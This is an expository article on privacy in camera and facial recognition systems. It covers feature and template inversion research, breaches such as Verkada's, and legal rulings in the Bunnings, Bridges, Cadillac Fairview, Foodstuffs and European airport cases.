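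Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, rebuilt images from the features of five modern vision networks without using any knowledge of how those networks were built. Their method produced better images than earlier methods, even when the features had been compressed or deliberately defended. The rebuilt images are partly guesswork, because the features do not determine every detail and the generating network fills the gaps with plausible content. A rebuilt face could therefore look sharp but not match anyone who was there.

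Perera and colleagues also point out that the same method has legitimate uses. A guard could reconstruct the scene behind an alert to check it. The operator could then truthfully say that its cameras send no images, even though its staff look at reconstructed ones.

Some defences are weaker than they look. Many current networks cut a picture into small patches and turn each into a list of numbers called a token. One defence is to shuffle the tokens before sending them. In *Position Matters*, Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026) measured how closely rebuilt pictures resembled the originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. Shuffling cut the average from 0.70 to 0.25 when the attack assumed that the tokens arrived in order. But each token still carries traces of its original position, so the researchers trained a network to work out the positions and put the tokens back, which largely undid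 the shuffling.

Dropping some tokens protected the picture better but reduced accuracy, and a good deal still leaked when the remaining tokens were informative enough. Leggio and colleagues propose a defence that removes the position information on the device and retrains the device's part of the network to work without it. This made reconstruction much harder while preserving accuracy on the intended task. They tested it against their own attack, so a better attack might recover more.

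*A Real-Time Privacy-Preserving Behavior Recognition System via Edge-Cloud Collaboration* (Song, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera that China Telecom's AI institute installed in a public restroom to detect falls, smoking and bullying. The device finds faces and private body parts, alters the image so that the network gives them little weight, converts the result into features with added noise, and sends those to the cloud. Managers see only text alerts and an abstract view of the room. According to the researchers, nobody can rebuild the original image.

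The system's developers report no attempt to reconstruct images from its features, and they list stronger formal guarantees as future work. Perera and colleagues did not attack this system, and it may resist better than the networks they tried. But features from ordinary networks have turned out to retain much of the original image, and it's reasonable to assume that this system's features do too until someone skilled has tried to invert them and published the result.

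A later version, described in *Privacy-Aware Camera 2.0 Technical Report* (Song, Tian and colleagues, 2026), addresses a problem with text alerts, which left managers unable to tell what had happened in a dispute. The camera erases people from the frame and sends the cloud the empty background as an ordinary picture file, along with the positions of people's joints and a feature vector. The cloud then draws simplified figures back into the scene.

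The camera replaces people with drawn figures before it computes the features, so an attacker who inverted the features should recover the drawn figures. This is a better argument for privacy than added noise. The weak point is the erasing, because if the software misses an arm behind a cubicle door or a reflection in the mirror, those pixels go to the cloud in the background picture. The researchers call the original images "mathematically unreconstructable" but report no experiment, so nobody outside the project knows how often the erasing fails.

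### The Verkada breach

Verkada, a Californian company, sells cameras that customers manage through a website. According to the company history in a Verkada white paper (2024), its cameras did only some of their analysis on the device in 2018 and 2019. They detected people, then sent close-up pictures of them to Amazon's data centres, where other software classified their attributes. The cameras also uploaded a small picture of the whole scene every 20 seconds. Customers could watch live video from anywhere, and so could Verkada's support staff. An executive, however, told Security Informed, a trade site, that all data "is instantly analyzed and processed at the camera" and that the footage is stored there too.

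On 8 March 2021, intruders entered Verkada's systems through a support server that the company had misconfigured and left open to the internet. They used an administrator's credentials, which they found on the server, to log in as support staff. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024), they had access to more than 150,000 live cameras and watched patients in psychiatric hospitals, children at play and prisoners in their cells. Verkada learned of the breach when a news outlet contacted the company.

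Verkada's *Summary* (2021) of the incident gives a much smaller figure of at most 4,530 cameras, at 68 organisations, because it counts only the cameras the intruders opened, not all those they could have opened. The intruders also ran 15 searches with People Analytics, a tool that finds images of people by features such as clothing colour or face.

Fortune (2021) also cited an earlier report that Verkada's own employees had shared photographs of female colleagues from the company's office cameras, with sexually explicit comments. The FTC later required Verkada to set up a security programme with outside audits. The $2.95 million penalty in the same settlement was for spam emails.

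If Verkada's cameras had worked like the Graz prototype, the same break-in would have exposed lines of text about people entering and leaving, but no images of patients in hospital beds. The protection would have come from having no live view, stored footage or uploaded pictures. Running the detector on the camera would not have been enough, because Verkada's cameras already did that.

Even then, the intruders could have got in through remote maintenance. The commands they sent to 25 cameras were harmless checks, but someone who can run commands on a camera may be able to install software that sends its frames elsewhere. Any device that accepts remote updates has some version of this weakness.

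Keeping video out of the cloud does not protect it if strangers can connect to the camera directly. In December 2025, a reporter for 404 Media stood at a crossroads in Bakersfield, California, and watched himself live on his phone without logging in. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* describes at least 60 exposed cameras from Flock, the company whose software error had opened San Diego's data to other agencies. Anyone could download 30 days of video or change the settings. The cameras can zoom in on people and follow them automatically, and the exposed feeds included children on playground swings.

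### Local facial recognition

On-device analysis limits who receives raw images but does much less to limit what the software infers from them. A camera that makes a face template, compares it with a watchlist and sends the message "barred man at door 3" has identified somebody just as a data centre would have. Rite Aid's blurry enrolment photographs would have produced the same false matches if the matching had run on a computer in the store.

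Local matching helps people who are on no list, because their templates don't need to leave the shop and nobody elsewhere can use them to link their visits. It may increase the risk for people on the watchlist, because a camera that matches faces by itself needs a copy of the watchlist templates. A chain with 200 shops would have at least 200 copies, some of them in devices that a thief could steal. An operator can reduce that risk by encrypting the list or keeping it on one guarded server in each shop.

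### China's local storage rule

China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), issued jointly by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the police ministry, took effect on 1 June 2025. By default, Article 8 requires operators to store facial information inside the facial recognition device and forbids them to send it over the internet.

The rule does not apply where another law or administrative regulation provides otherwise, or where the person has given separate consent. A shop could hardly get separate consent from everyone who walks past a camera, so the consent exception should matter more for services that people sign up to, such as paying by face. The first exception is potentially much wider, because its scope depends on every other law and regulation that deals with face data.

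The measures define a facial recognition device as a "terminal device" that uses the technology to tell people apart. This clearly covers a camera that does its own matching, but it is less clear whether it covers a back-office server that handles twenty cameras. The measures also do not apply to processing faces for research or for training algorithms within mainland China, so the storage rule does not protect face data that a company uses for those purposes.

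The rule restricts where face data may go but does not prevent local identification, which other articles regulate. Article 13 allows facial recognition equipment in public spaces only where public security requires it, with clear signs, and bans it from places such as public restrooms and changing rooms. China Telecom's restroom camera presumably falls outside the ban if it works as described, because it does not try to identify anyone. Under Article 15, an operator that has stored the faces of 100,000 people must register with the authorities within 30 working days, even if it stores them locally.

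## Deleting images and unmatched faces

Images kept only on a shop's own disks can still be stored for a month, and anyone who gets into its network in that time can copy them. Deleting images sooner shortens this period of risk. San Diego's five-day limit on keeping streetlight footage did not stop detectives from using it, but operators of watchlist systems say they delete unmatched faces much faster, within a minute or even a few thousandths of a second. This promise usually covers only one copy of the face, though camera systems tend to make several.

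### Where the copies are

When the woman walks through the supermarket door, the camera frame showing her goes into the analysis computer's working memory (RAM), the fast storage it uses for its current work. The software crops her face from the frame and computes a template, so the memory now contains all three. If she matches nobody, the program releases the space, but the old contents remain until the computer writes something else there. On a busy system, the next frame replaces them almost at once. However, a computer that runs short of memory may move some of its contents to disk, and some computers save the contents when a program crashes so that an engineer can look for the fault.

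Many systems also keep a buffer of the last half-minute or so of video, continually recording over it. This lets a guard who receives an alert see what happened just before it. When an alert goes off, the system saves the clip, including any bystanders in it.

Debugging logs are easier to forget. Engineers installing a system may set it to save the faces it gets wrong so that they can adjust it. The pictures aren't needed afterwards, but someone has to remember to turn off the setting.

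Backups often run every night, so a clip the operator deletes on Tuesday may survive in Monday's backup until that backup expires. Even on the original disk, deleting a file normally removes only its entry in an index, and recovery software can often read the contents until new data replaces them. Operators can avoid this by encrypting the files and destroying the key.

The software supplier may also have copies, on servers that the operator does not control. The OAIC advises operators to ask the supplier to confirm deletion when the contract ends, and to set an expiry time for each kind of data so that it is deleted automatically. It also suggests that a shop may not need to keep a person's template even after a match, if footage of the incident and a note of the match would be enough.

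### The ordinary security recording

The largest copy left after deletion is often the ordinary security recording, because shops that add facial recognition seldom turn off their existing recorders.

Foodstuffs North Island, which franchises more than 300 supermarket stores in New Zealand, uses facial recognition in some of them to spot people who have previously been violent or stolen expensive goods. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) gives a separate retention period for each kind of data in the recognition system:

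| Data | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|
| Image and template of a visitor who matches nobody | Up to 60 seconds |
| Image and template of a visitor who matches | Until midnight the same day |
| Record of the alert, without the image or template | Three years |
| Watchlist entry for an accomplice | Three months |
| Watchlist entry for an offender | Up to two years |

These periods do not cover ordinary security footage, which goes to a separate system through its own feed, even when both systems use the same camera. Staff rely on that footage to build the watchlist. If a woman matches nobody on Monday, the recognition system deletes her data within a minute. If staff decide on Tuesday that she stole something expensive, they can find her in Monday's footage and enrol her face.

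The recording therefore limits how much deletion can protect privacy, but an innocent visitor may need the footage. In Cardiff, the shop's footage showed Byron Long paying for the goods he was accused of stealing. Had the shop deleted everything within a minute, his only evidence would have been his word and perhaps a receipt.

### Four milliseconds at Bunnings

Bunnings, an Australian chain of hardware warehouses, ran facial recognition in 63 stores between November 2018 and November 2021. Its watchlist held a few hundred people it considered a risk because of violent or criminal conduct, according to Pinsent Masons' *Australian tribunal decision helps shape how businesses use facial recognition technology*. Security cameras filmed customers entering, and a server in the store turned each face into a template and compared it with the list. When there was no match, the system deleted the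 image and the template. This took 4.17 milliseconds on average. At fifteen frames a second, a new frame arrives every 67 milliseconds, so the system would finish with each face well before the next frame.

Australia's Privacy Commissioner ruled against Bunnings in 2024, and the company took the case to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can reconsider such decisions. Much of the argument concerned the meaning of "collection", because the Privacy Act restricts the personal information that a company collects for inclusion in a record. Bunnings argued that its system merely "created" templates during matching and held them briefly in working memory (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki, 2026, *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology*). On that view, it had collected nothing about the people who did not match.

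The tribunal rejected this on 4 February 2026. According to the law firm KWM's *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*, the tribunal reasoned that the cameras and servers worked as one system, which held each face in order to compare it, and that working memory could count as a record. It mattered why the company held the information, not for how long. Bunnings had in any case conceded that the law sets no minimum time, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Administrative Review Tribunal upholds Bunnings use of facial recognition technology*. The tribunal also treated making a template from a picture as collection, so deleting the picture would not have helped a company that kept the template.

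This seems right, because the matching happens during those four milliseconds. The system needs to hold a listed person's face only that long for staff to receive an alert and ask him to leave. If the law applied only to longer storage, a company could avoid it by buying a faster computer and keep doing the same thing to its customers.

Bunnings nevertheless won on the main issue. The tribunal accepted that the company could scan faces without consent because it reasonably believed it needed to in order to deal with repeat offenders. To decide whether that belief was reasonable, the tribunal weighed the intrusion on customers against the benefits, and counted the quick deletion in the company's favour. It also considered that hackers were unlikely to get the data and that nobody could rebuild a face from this system's templates.

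The tribunal could reject the four-millisecond retention of unmatched faces as a defence on collection yet accept it on proportionality because a company either collects a face or doesn't, while the degree of intrusion depends on what could happen to the data later. Once the unmatched templates were deleted, nobody could steal them in bulk, use them for advertising or compare them with the same customer's next visit. Bunnings also lost nothing by deleting them. A watchlist system has no further use for the face of someone who is not on the list, so an operator that keeps such faces needs some other reason.

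The decision leaves open whether facial recognition was objectively necessary, because the tribunal only had to decide whether Bunnings had reasonable grounds for thinking so. The tribunal also stressed that the stores are unusual, with several entrances and shelves full of axes and screwdrivers. It upheld the Commissioner's findings that Bunnings had given customers inadequate notice and had not properly assessed the risks beforehand. The Commissioner did not appeal, and she told retailers in OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision* to treat the decision as a case study rather than "a green light". Bunnings plans to bring the technology back from early 2027, starting in South Australia, according to iTnews' *Bunnings to deploy facial recognition from early 2027*.

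### The Bridges judgment

South Wales Police used cameras to compare passers-by with a watchlist. The system immediately deleted the image and template of anyone who did not match, but the police kept the ordinary camera feed for 31 days. English judges considered the system in the case of Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, who said the police had scanned him twice, once while he was shopping and once at a protest.

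In 2019 the High Court held that the scanning engaged Bridges' right to a private life, no matter how briefly the police held his data. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020) quotes the judges comparing face templates with fingerprints and DNA. The judges called such information "intrinsically private", even though anyone in the street can see a face.

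In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the police had acted unlawfully. The court found that the rules left individual officers too free to decide whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, that the force's data protection assessment was deficient, and that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. Deleting unmatched faces more quickly would not have fixed these problems.

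The court did agree that the use of the cameras was proportionate. It considered the effect on Bridges negligible and held that a negligible effect does not carry more weight because many other people experience it too. That is open to dispute, since scanning a whole city centre gives a police force a power over the crowd that scanning one man would not. New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, by contrast, later judged the supermarket system's intrusion to be high because the cameras collected every visitor's face, and then asked whether the safeguards reduced it enough.

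### Five million templates in Canada

Deletion can also work exactly as described and still leave the sensitive data behind. Cadillac Fairview, one of North America's largest owners of shopping centres, put cameras behind the glass of the touch-screen maps in its Canadian malls. In June and July 2018, software in 12 malls estimated the age and gender of people who came into view. The public found out when somebody photographed a map in Calgary that was displaying program code with the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer" and posted the picture on Reddit. (An error message exposed facial analysis in vending machines at the University of Waterloo in a similar way in 2024.)

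Cadillac Fairview told the privacy regulators of Canada, Alberta and British Columbia that the system created no images outside testing and kept only anonymous age and gender estimates. It also hired a professor of engineering, who concluded from parts of the program's code and some correspondence that nobody could trace the estimates back to a customer. The regulators copied data from one of the maps and obtained the database of Mappedin, the supplier that ran the software.

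They found that the software did overwrite each picture of a face within milliseconds. But first it used FaceNet, a facial recognition program, to turn the face into a template so it could tell apart the people in front of the screen. It then sent the template to Mappedin with the age and gender estimates, the time, the location, and numbers identifying the camera and the face. Mappedin's database, on a server it had taken out of service, held 5,061,324 templates from an unknown number of people.

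Mappedin could not explain why it had kept the templates, because the person who wrote that part of the program had left. There was no sign that anyone had used them to identify shoppers. The regulators accepted that an age and gender estimate would not be personal information by itself, but held that it became personal information when stored with a template, a place and a time.

Sixteen hours of video also remained, which Mappedin had recorded at two malls in Ontario while calibrating the system in the spring of 2018. Three of the sixteen recordings had sound. A rule about live images does not cover leftover test data like this.

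Cadillac Fairview switched the system off in July 2018 and later deleted the templates and recordings, apart from what it had to keep for legal reasons. It continued to deny that the system had collected personal information. Its managers may not have known about the templates, but the company could not have deleted data on schedule without knowing that the data existed. The investigators discovered the templates only by analysing data copied from one of the maps, and then confirmed the finding in Mappedin's database, neither of which a shopper could have done.

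### The border agency's contractor

A contractor can also copy images against the rules. In 2018 and 2019, US Customs and Border Protection tested cameras that photographed people in vehicles at a border crossing in Texas. Perceptics, a subcontractor, transferred images from the test to its own network without permission, and hackers then broke into that network. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the agency, reported in 2020 that the breach had exposed about 184,000 images of travellers and that at least 19 had appeared on the dark web, which ordinary browsers cannot reach.

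Even if the border agency had deleted every image from its own computers on time, the hackers would still have got Perceptics' copies. A written ban did not prevent the copying, because the subcontractor's staff had access to the equipment and could take images away on a portable drive. Encrypting the images on the device, with a key that maintenance staff did not hold, would have made those copies useless.

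### The Foodstuffs trial

The largest published test of a system that deletes unmatched faces took place in New Zealand, where Foodstuffs North Island ran a trial in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024. The Privacy Commissioner recommended the trial and monitored it. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology*, the system made 225,972,004 face scans, including many of the same people, and deleted 99.999% of the scans within a minute. It raised 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208.

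The remaining 0.001% is about 2,260 scans, which, allowing for rounding, would match the number of alerts if the system kept only the faces that produced one. The inquiry's published summary does not explain how the 99.999% was measured, so it is weaker evidence of deletion than a search of the servers like the one in Canada.

The trial's numbers also allow a rough estimate of what the deletion achieved. Each store averaged about 42,000 scans a day, or about 0.84 a second if it opened for 14 hours. The average number of faces in the system at any moment is the arrival rate multiplied by the time each face stays, which is at most

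0.84 × 60 = 50

If a store deleted images after 4.17 milliseconds, as Bunnings did, its memory would hold an average of 0.0035 faces and would contain none more than 99% of the time. An intruder who copied a store's memory once would get up to about fifty faces. If the ordinary recorder keeps footage for 30 days, copying that footage would give the intruder the equivalent of more than a million scans. Quick deletion protects much less against an intruder who stays in the system and copies each face as it arrives.

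The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* reports that a supermarket trial of facial recognition technology (FRT) complied with the Privacy Act. The Commissioner listed the immediate deletion of unmatched images first among the safeguards and concluded that there was "very little privacy impact" on most people who entered the stores. Other safeguards included separate watchlists for each store, a ban on enrolling children, and a check of every alert by two trained staff.

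#### Wrong matches

Deletion protects only the people whom the system correctly ignores. In the Foodstuffs trial, staff did not confirm 534 of the 1,742 alerts, or 31%. That is only about one for every 423,000 scans, but confirmed matches were also rare, so unconfirmed alerts made up a large share of the total (the base-rate effect). The stores set the match threshold at 90% and raised it to 92.5% during the trial. Far fewer than 90% of alerts proved correct, because the threshold sets how similar two faces must be, not how likely a match is to be correct. Foodstuffs has since raised it to 93%.

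Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* quotes the company's lawyer as saying that it had "gotten it right over 98% of the time". That figure can hardly refer to the software alone, but it makes sense if the company counted alerts that staff rejected in time as successes.

The staff checks sometimes failed as well. *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a critical post by Sagen for a civil liberties group, cites the full inquiry report for up to 13 cases in which staff approached somebody before two of them had verified the match, or found out afterwards that they had the wrong person. For another 104 alerts, the stores' notes were too unclear to show whether staff had confirmed the match, approached the person, or both. Sagen adds these together to get 117 potential failures, which is an upper limit. The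 evaluator, whom Sagen also quotes, judged that facial recognition probably increased the number of people whom staff wrongly approached, because staff approached more people overall.

The trial also did not settle whether the errors affected some groups more than others. According to Sagen, its records do not show the ethnicity of the people wrongly matched. The Commissioner wrote in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) that he could not be completely confident about bias against Māori and Pacific people, because the developers had not trained the software on New Zealand's population.

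#### The effect on crime

Scarlatti, an analytics firm that Foodstuffs paid to evaluate the trial, estimated that facial recognition reduced serious harmful behaviour by about 16% and prevented about 100 incidents, such as assaults and abuse. According to RNZ (2024), New Zealand's public broadcaster, about half of the reduction came from staff approaching people the system flagged. Foodstuffs now says the trial prevented about 115 incidents and reports an estimate of 369 by July 2026, with serious harmful behaviour down by 13%, shoplifting by 23% and breaches of trespass notices by 31%.

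These estimates are better than the before-and-after figures that retailers usually publish, but the design had a serious weakness. Scarlatti had planned to compare the 25 stores with others that did not use the technology. The comparison stores lost interest and reported less reliably, so the evaluation relied mainly on changes over time. The stores had also not been assigned at random. Recorded incidents across the company were up 41% in a year, according to its own figures for July to September 2024. The estimated benefit therefore depends heavily on what the evaluators assumed would have happened without the cameras. The Commissioner had proposed the trial and advised on its safeguards, which gave him good access but also, as Sagen points out, some stake in the result.

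The trial did not test the effect of deletion, since no store kept unmatched faces for comparison. Deletion probably made no difference to crime, because the system looks only for people on the list.

#### Deleting the evidence of a mistake

Fast deletion makes mistaken matches harder to investigate. Under Foodstuffs' current rules, the recognition system deletes the matched image and template at midnight and keeps only a written record of the alert. If staff wrongly stop a man on Friday evening and he complains on Monday, nobody can check the picture that triggered the alert. The store would have to find him in the ordinary security footage, if it still has it, or rely on the kind of notes that left many of the trial's alerts unresolved. Foodstuffs could instead keep the matched image for a few weeks, encrypted and available only to the people who handle complaints, and still delete everyone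 else's within a minute.

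## What a stored face template gives away

An operator that deletes unmatched faces within a minute still has to keep the templates on its watchlist. Operators commonly assure the public that a template is only a string of numbers. The Australian tribunal in the Bunnings case accepted a version of this claim, finding that nobody could rebuild a face from that system's templates. A person would learn nothing by looking at the numbers, but a thief would analyze them with software.

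### Linking people without a picture

Two templates of the same face lie close together, so anyone who holds both can link them. Suppose a gym stores its members' templates beside their names, while a pharmacy stores its visitors' templates with only a date and time, and a thief copies both lists. To keep the sums short, take templates of four numbers again. The gym's entry for one member is 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, and a nameless entry from the pharmacy is 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8. Their similarity score is

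0.02 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.56 = 0.98

The thief can now be fairly confident which gym member went to the pharmacy on Tuesday evening, without seeing a photograph of her. The five million nameless templates from Cadillac Fairview's malls would have allowed the same kind of comparison.

Linking two long lists would also produce false matches. Two lists of 10,000 people each make 100 million pairs. If one pair of strangers in a million matches by chance, the thief gets about a hundred false links.

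The lists also have to come from the same recognition model, because each model arranges its numbers differently. Research on rebuilding faces suggests that this is a weak obstacle.

### Rebuilding a face

To rebuild a face, an attacker needs a leaked template and a way to run pictures through the model that made it. The attacker then trains a network on public portraits and their templates, as in the attack on split inference. The network generates a new face whose template should be close to the leaked one, but the hair, lighting and background are made up.

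Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, used an existing image generator that draws faces from one recognition model's templates. They trained only a small mapping network to convert other models' templates into the kind the generator accepts. Drawing one face then took less than three seconds.

They tested the method on portraits of 1,000 people who were not in the mapping's training data. They generated five faces from each template and submitted them to four other recognition models, counting a success whenever a model accepted a generated face as the real person. They set each model to a false acceptance rate of 1%, so it would wrongly accept one stranger in a hundred.

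On average, the four models accepted 83.7% of the faces reconstructed from one ordinary recognition model's templates and 77.2% of those reconstructed from another's. Han and colleagues also attacked four models designed to protect privacy by disguising the picture before the network analyses it. These attacks succeeded 67.6% to 84.4% of the time, so the disguise helped little. It hides what the picture looks like, but the template must still identify the person for the model to work.

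Without the mapping, the generator's faces passed only 5% to 8% of the time. Templates from different models are therefore not interchangeable, but a small network can translate between them. Even if the gym and the pharmacy used different software, someone who could run both models could probably link their lists, though Han and colleagues did not test this.

#### How far the results carry over to shops

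The main test used sharp portraits. When Han and colleagues used photographs only 112 pixels square, the average for the first ordinary model fell from 83.7% to 63.3%. A template made from a ceiling camera's view of a moving man in a cap would probably be even harder to invert. The test conditions are therefore closer to those of an airport that enrols passengers with a careful selfie than those of a shop that enrols people from security footage.

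The threshold was also lenient. George, Yeh and colleagues at the identity-checking company Persona write in *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) that operators aim for a false acceptance rate between one in 10,000 and one in a million, which is 100 to 10,000 times stricter. Many of the rebuilt faces might fail at such a setting.

In *LBFTI*, Shen, Gan and Xia (2026) ran a harder test, comparing each rebuilt face with other photographs of the same person as well as the one used to make the template. They set the false acceptance rate at 0.1%. On a varied set of photographs of 5,749 people, 95% of the rebuilt faces matched another photograph of the right person. On a second set, where each person's photographs vary widely in age, lighting and pose, only 33% did. Part of that drop is probably unrelated to the attack, since real photographs taken decades apart also match less well.

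It is easier to rebuild a face that fools software than one that looks like the person. Shen and colleagues note that faces rebuilt by earlier methods often pass a face-recognition check even though the eyes or mouth look wrong to a person. They designed their method to fix this, and 85% of the people they surveyed judged its faces closer to the originals than those of rival methods. But the survey only ranked the methods, so it is not known whether a friend would recognise the person in a rebuilt picture. For now, a stolen template is probably more useful for getting past a face-scanning gate than for finding out what a stranger looks like.

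#### Partial templates, match scores and traits

Some systems split each template between servers so that one theft never yields a whole one. This helps, but part of a template can be enough to reconstruct a face that a recognition model accepts. One of the four models that Han and colleagues tested accepted 76.1% of the faces they reconstructed from complete templates, and 32.5% of those reconstructed from less than 30% of a template's numbers.

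In *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) rebuilt faces without a template, using only the similarity scores that a recognition system returned for successive test pictures. Each face took tens of thousands of attempts, so an operator can make this attack much harder by hiding the exact scores and limiting attempts.

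A template can also reveal a person's traits. Han and colleagues cite earlier research that extracted sex, age and race from templates, so an operator that promises not to use facial analysis could run it years later on the templates it has kept.

Some camera systems don't need face templates. George and colleagues studied four general image models, which turn a picture into a list of numbers but were not trained to recognise people. At strict matching thresholds, the lists contained little that identified a person, and attempts to rebuild faces from them failed. Removing the part of the numbers that differs most between people brought identification close to chance, while the lists remained useful for tasks such as finding copies of a picture. The researchers caution that a failed attack does not prove privacy. Still, an advertising screen that only has to tell apart the people in front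 of it could probably use such a model, or a summary of their clothes, instead of a recognition model.

### Protecting the stored numbers

One defence makes templates revocable. The system scrambles each template with a function controlled by a secret number and stores only the result. When the person returns, it scrambles the new template the same way, and the two results are still close enough to match. After a leak, the operator changes the secret number and enrols everybody again, so the stolen templates no longer match the stored ones. Changing the number does not help anyone whose face an attacker has already rebuilt.

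Han and colleagues attacked three such schemes by training their mapping directly on scrambled templates from one of the privacy-protecting models. The table shows the share of rebuilt faces that passed, first averaged over the four test models and then for MobileFace, a small network meant for phones and the easiest of the four to fool.

| Protection | Average | MobileFace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% | 98.3% |
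| MLP-Hash | 66.2% | 82.1% |
| SlerpFace | 28.0% | 79.4% |
| PolyProtect | 19.6% | 50.3% |

MLP-Hash may have done badly partly because Han and colleagues used the same secret for everybody, so the mapping had to learn only one kind of scrambling. Its designers intended each user to have a separate secret. PolyProtect had a separate secret for each person and held up best. Even so, an average of 19.6% is about twenty times what a random stranger's face would achieve at that threshold.

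A separate secret for each person suits a phone or an airport gate, where the person says who she is and the system can look up her secret. Shop visitors don't identify themselves, so the shop would have to scramble each visitor's template with the secret of every person on the watchlist in turn, or use one secret for the whole list, as in the MLP-Hash test. Either way, the matching computer needs access to the secrets, and a thief who copies its contents may get them along with the templates.

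A second defence compares templates while they are encrypted. Ordinary encryption protects a stored list, but the computer has to decrypt it before matching. Homomorphic encryption removes that step by letting a server multiply and add encrypted numbers without being able to read them. A similarity score is a sum of products, so the server can compute it in encrypted form, and only the holder of the key can read the result. Matching this way is slow. Templates often have 512 numbers, so checking one visitor against 10,000 entries takes about five million multiplications, and each takes far longer on encrypted numbers. Han and colleagues remark that encryption and some kinds of hashing require a lot of computing and make recognition less accurate, but they did not attack an encrypted system. The scores would also need protection, because Razzhigaev and colleagues reconstructed faces from scores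 alone.

Giving each venue its own secret for scrambling templates is meant to stop a thief from linking one person's records across venues. If the gym and the pharmacy use different secrets, their entries for the same woman no longer lie close together, and a thief needs the secrets as well as the lists to match them. Neither Han and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues tested this, so the case for it rests on the design. Separate secrets also conflict with products some suppliers sell, such as Facewatch's shared watchlist, which works only if an entry from one shop can produce a match in another. Shops could instead share photographs and compute their own templates, but then raw images would travel between companies.

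### Who holds the template

All these schemes protect people better if the operator doesn't hold the key. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, examined this in 2024 after France's regulator asked about airports that use facial recognition to speed up security checks, bag drop, boarding and lounge entry. The EDPB's *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024) compares four arrangements for passengers who have signed up:

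| Where the template is | Who can unlock it | Storage period | The EDPB's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passenger's phone, or a printout | The passenger | Until she erases it | Acceptable in principle, with safeguards |
| A database at the airport | The passenger, with a key on her phone | For example, a year after her last flight | Acceptable in principle, if the airport can justify the period |
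| A database at the airport | The airport | Typically 48 hours | Not compatible with the GDPR |
| The airline's cloud service | The airline or its supplier | Possibly as long as she has an account | Not compatible with the GDPR |

In the second arrangement, the templates are stored in a central database, but the airport does not control them because each passenger holds the key to her own. At a checkpoint, she shows a QR code containing the key. The checkpoint sends the database an index number, which reveals nothing about her, and receives her encrypted template. It decrypts the template, compares it with her face and passes on only whether they match. Somebody who stole the database could not read the templates.

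In the third arrangement, the airport holds the keys and compares each face with those of all the passengers it expects over several days. The EDPB objected that one breach could expose everyone in the database, with irreversible effects. It did not consider deleting the data after 48 hours a sufficient safeguard, because the airport could change the period at any time. It also found that an airport could get a similar result by less intrusive means, such as staff checking documents. Where nobody currently checks passengers' identity, the EDPB opposes adding a face check.

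The opinion covers neither shops nor the police, and its preferred designs would not work for a watchlist. They depend on passengers who want to be recognised, whereas someone barred from a shop will not supply a template. A watchlist needs a search of many templates under the operator's control, the design the EDPB rejected for airports. The same security risks apply in shops, but the EDPB's conclusion doesn't automatically apply because shops have a different purpose.

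#### Milan Linate

Milan's Linate airport ran a system called FaceBoarding from 7 May 2024 to 16 September 2025. Passengers on some flights could enrol at a kiosk or through an app and then pass security and boarding gates by showing their faces. SEA, the company that runs the airport, told Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, that passengers had a high level of control because the app stored their credentials only on their own phones.

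According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 12 marzo 2026* (2026), inspectors who visited in July 2025 found that the phone held the passenger's identity details and selfie, while the template was only in SEA's central database. But SEA told app users in its privacy notice that the template stayed exclusively on their phones.

The database also held the templates unencrypted. SEA had encrypted the passport and boarding-pass details with a key it changed every week, but not the templates, the one item a passenger can't replace. It argued that an intruder would struggle to connect the templates to names because it kept them on a separate server with its own firewall. The Garante did not consider this enough. A nameless template can still be linked to any other list that contains the same face, so separating it from the name gives limited protection.

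By the end of July 2025, 24,550 passengers had enrolled, about 0.75% of those on the flights concerned. Of these, 22,212 had chosen a long-term programme under which SEA kept their data until the end of the year. The Garante found that up to twelve months was too long to keep such data in a central database.

The system also made templates of people who had never enrolled, because the three face-scanning gates at the entrance to security were open to everybody and scanned each person who walked through. SEA said it deleted these templates within 1.5 seconds, but the Garante ruled that SEA had no legal basis for making them, however briefly it kept them. Reuters' *Italy privacy watchdog halts facial recognition at Milan airport* (2025) gives the same reason for the provisional order that stopped the system in September.

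SEA encrypted the templates two days before that order and had deleted all the passengers' data by 8 October. It protested that the Garante had inspected an earlier trial in 2023 without objecting. The Garante replied that the trial had used a different design from another supplier. In its final decision, in March 2026, the Garante declared the processing unlawful but required no further corrective measures because SEA had already stopped it.

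#### Aena

Aena, which runs Spain's airports, received a much heavier fine for a biometric boarding programme. *Resolución de 4 de marzo de 2026* (2026), a list of large fines published by Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, lists a fine of €10,043,002 for breaching the GDPR's rule on privacy impact assessments. The law firm CMS calls it the largest data protection fine in Spain to that date and explains that Aena's assessment did not show that the processing was necessary and proportionate. The agency also suspended the programme and, according to Biometric Update's *Spanish airport operator Aena fined $11M over biometric boarding program*, pointed to the risks of storing the data centrally.

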